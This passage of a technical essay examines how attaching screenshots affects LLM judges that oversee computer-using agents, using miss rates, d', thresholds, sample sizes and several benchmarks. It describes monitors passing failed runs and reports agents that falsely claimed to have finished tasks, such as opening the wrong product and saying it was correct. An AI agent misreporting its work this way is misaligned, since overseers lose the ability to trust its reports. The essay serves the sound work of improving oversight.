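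In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), adding a screenshot had a similarly mixed effect on predictions of when a person will step in to correct a web agent. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.9%, but macro F1, which weights rare and common outcomes equally, fell from 0.208 to 0.160.

Two very different judges can also have similar accuracy. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 multimodal judges on 1,019 runs by computer-using agents, and 57% of the runs had failed. The last two columns below are calculated from their results, counting a failed run as one the judge should flag.

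| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs missed | Successful runs flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 26.0% | 4.5% | 2.3 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 2.6 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hard runs only | 69.7% | 30.3% | 30.2% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are almost equally accurate on a balanced benchmark, but Gemini misses more than three times as many failures. If only 20 runs in 1,000 were bad, the same error rates would give GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 73% and Gemini 95%. Yet GPT-5.2 would miss fewer than 2 of the 20 bad runs, and Gemini would miss about 5. Accuracy on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will do where bad cases are rare. Claude Opus 4.8 lost more than half its sensitivity on the hard runs, while its threshold hardly changed.

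### How many transcripts does the test need?

Because every run uses the same transcripts, the operator can compare verdicts one by one. Only the verdicts that change give any information about the effect of the attachment. If f is the share of verdicts that flip and δ is the net change in accuracy, the number of transcripts needed is roughly

n = 7.85 · f / δ²

If 10% of verdicts flip and accuracy falls by a net 2.5 points, about 1,250 transcripts, each judged under both conditions, give an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. On average, 78 verdicts would get worse and 47 would get better. McNemar's test, which Zhang and colleagues used for some of their comparisons, measures how likely a split at least that uneven would be by chance. Using separate transcripts for each condition would require around 3,600 per condition for a judge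 that is about 84% accurate.

This calculation is for accuracy, and an overseer's misses need a separate one. In the invented case, the share of bad transcripts caught fell from 84% to 69%. Suppose the judge caught 20% of all bad transcripts only without the image and 5% only with it. About 90 bad transcripts would then be enough to detect the drop. At the natural rate of 2%, an operator would have to label about 4,500 transcripts to find that many. Adding known bad transcripts to the test set takes much less labeling, and the operator can then apply the measured error rates to the real mix of good and bad transcripts.

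Labeling accounts for most of the expense. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours of human work labeling their 1,019 runs, or 47 minutes each, including a second check of the hard ones. The labels can be reused, and running GPT-5.5 on the whole set cost $45, so doing that seven times would cost about $315.

An operator can do part of the test without labels, by counting how many transcripts the overseer flags with and without the image. In the invented case, it flags 172 with text alone and 79 with the image. The counts can't show whether the image prevented false alarms or caused misses, but a drop this large is reason enough to label transcripts and find out.

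A repeat run on the same input shows how many verdicts flip by chance. Sun and colleagues found that changing which screenshots a judge got, or removing a marker that showed where the agent had clicked, flipped 5% to 7% of verdicts and left accuracy almost unchanged. Rerunning the same input flipped 6% to 9%, so they concluded that the changes were no bigger than noise. But those reruns used a temperature of 0.7, while the screenshot tests always took the most probable token. Reruns that also took the most probable token would probably disagree less, so some of the 5% to 7% may be a real effect. The repeat run should use the same settings the judge will use in practice.

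With several runs and two kinds of error, some differences will look significant by chance. Twelve independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one false finding almost half the time. Choosing the main comparison in advance avoids much of this problem, and for an overseer the natural choice is the number of misses.

### What current evaluations cover

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test for current judges of text. The team had 13 VLMs label how a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" is used in each of 200 sentences, using four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal. Each model labeled every sentence alone, with a picture of the meaning used in the sentence, and with a picture of the opposite meaning. In the main comparison, the prompt told the model to ignore the picture. As a control, the team kept the picture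 and deleted that instruction. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed.

| Judge | Matching picture added | Misleading picture added | Picture kept, instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 21.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.1 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| Average of all 13 | 20.5 | 19.4 | 11.6 |

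Adding a picture changed about a fifth of the labels, but the share that matched the human majority barely changed. It was 54.4% with no picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. The labels also didn't follow what the pictures showed, since only 37% of the differences between labels given with matching and misleading pictures were in that direction.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The text-only prompt presumably had no instruction about a picture, so the main comparison changed the wording as well as the attachment. Omar and colleagues report the same pattern without the instruction. But they didn't repeat a run with identical input, and for GPT-5.2, adding a picture changed only 1 or 2 percentage points more of the labels than the small edit to the prompt did. A judge that answers yes or no might also be steadier, because in the seven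 strongest judges, 71% of the label differences between the two pictures left the phrase on the same side of the line between figurative and literal.

Both pictures related to the phrase, so the study can't show what effect a blank or unrelated image would have. Omar and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a judge report the prompt and any irrelevant context accompanying the text, which seems like the minimum an operator should do.

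Evaluations of judges for computer-using agents more often compare text with real screenshots. *RiOSWorld* (2025) ran a safety judge with and without screenshots under three prompts and found little difference overall, except in tasks involving office software and user accounts. *AJ-Bench* (2026) gave two judges a text outline of the screen, a screenshot or both. Screenshots alone worked best for Word tasks, and the combination worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the outline did about as well alone as with a screenshot. These comparisons help an operator decide whether to include screenshots, but they can't separate the effect of having an image attached from the value of what it shows. The test needs the blank and filler runs to do that.

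Sun and colleagues' benchmark is more useful for oversight than most because it reports misses and false alarms separately. They varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen and found no trend in accuracy, but they describe no test that removed the screenshots altogether. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by 7.2 points on average and flipping 22.7% of verdicts. In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task, often because the agent had claimed to be finished.

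### Evidence that only the screenshot holds

That last finding is also the best objection to judging from text alone. A transcript's text is largely the agent's own account of what it did, and a screenshot can contradict it. In one *AgentRewardBench* case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. A judge could not have caught the mistake without a screenshot.

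Text outlines of a screen also leave things out. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) describes phone agents that couldn't find the red button for ending a call, or tell how far someone had read in a book, until they had a screenshot. In *CogArena* (2026), which runs agents through behavioral experiments in a browser, removing screenshots cut scores by 31% to 53%. Scores fell even on tasks whose materials were text, so the agents may have been using the screenshots to navigate the page. Both studies tested agents, and a judge that reads a finished record doesn't have to find buttons, though it still has to know whether the agent pressed the right one.

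A screenshot may not be enough either. *VeriCUA* describes an agent that recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two judges passed the run, but a third, which could inspect the machine afterwards, found the extra clips in the media library.

An overseer that does slightly worse on text when screenshots are present may still be the better overseer, because it can catch bad transcripts that only the screenshots reveal. The operator has to weigh those catches against the loss on text, and can count both using the two groups of transcripts in the test.

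### Deployment choices and what they cost

If the text is enough to judge some kinds of transcript, the simplest choice is to leave out their images. This lowers the cost per transcript and exposes less private information, since a screenshot often shows more than the task involved. However, the operator might misclassify a kind of transcript and discard evidence. The exceptions in *RiOSWorld* suggest deciding separately for each type of task.

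Converting screenshots to text is a compromise. *ProAgentBench* (2026) replaced screenshots with text that software extracted from them, on a task where models decide whether a user needs help. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 51.6% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and from 52.5% to 54.9% for GPT-4o mini. This is weak evidence that conversion helps, because all four scores are close to chance if half the cases called for help. Conversion also loses the layout, color and icons that the phone agents needed.

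An operator can also **send text-only cases to a text-only judge**, as the results for reward models suggested. This avoids both forgetting and interference on those cases. But the operator must then maintain two judges, and their thresholds will differ unless someone adjusts them, so an agent whose runs went to the more lenient judge would look safer than it was.

**Setting a separate threshold for each type of input** works well if the attachment changes only how readily the judge flags text, not how well it tells good text from bad. The judge must give a score instead of just a verdict, and the operator needs labeled examples of each type, including enough bad ones. Even with 100 bad transcripts, the estimated share caught has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

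Changing the threshold cannot restore lost sensitivity. If an image lowered d' from 2 to 1.5 in the invented case, the operator could lower the threshold until the overseer caught 17 of the 20 bad transcripts again, but the overseer would raise about 302 false alarms instead of 156. This is a good reason to calculate d' and c separately before choosing a remedy.

**Voting** among judges seems to add little accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of the top three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best one, at several times the cost, because the judges tended to fail on the same runs. On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote can't identify which one. The voting rule can also change the threshold for accepting a run. *CUARewardBench* (2025) recommends accepting a run only if the judge accepts it under all of several prompts, which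 should reduce misses but raise more false alarms. That may suit an overseer better than a majority vote.

Upgrading the model can also move the threshold, so the operator should repeat the test after every model change. When *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an existing judge, accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%. But the share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 45% to 10%, and the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

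When a transcript needs images, the operator can attach only the relevant screenshots. *SeekJudge* (2026) finds the decisive screenshots before extracting evidence from them, which makes its largest prompt four to six times smaller. The judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* picks the most relevant screenshots for each requirement of the task. It also scores the run twice, once from the action history and once with the screenshots, to find claims that the screenshots don't support. An overseer could do the same and send transcripts with conflicting verdicts to a person. Judging this way takes roughly twice the compute, and if the verdicts conflict for a tenth of transcripts, someone has to read 100 of every 1,000.
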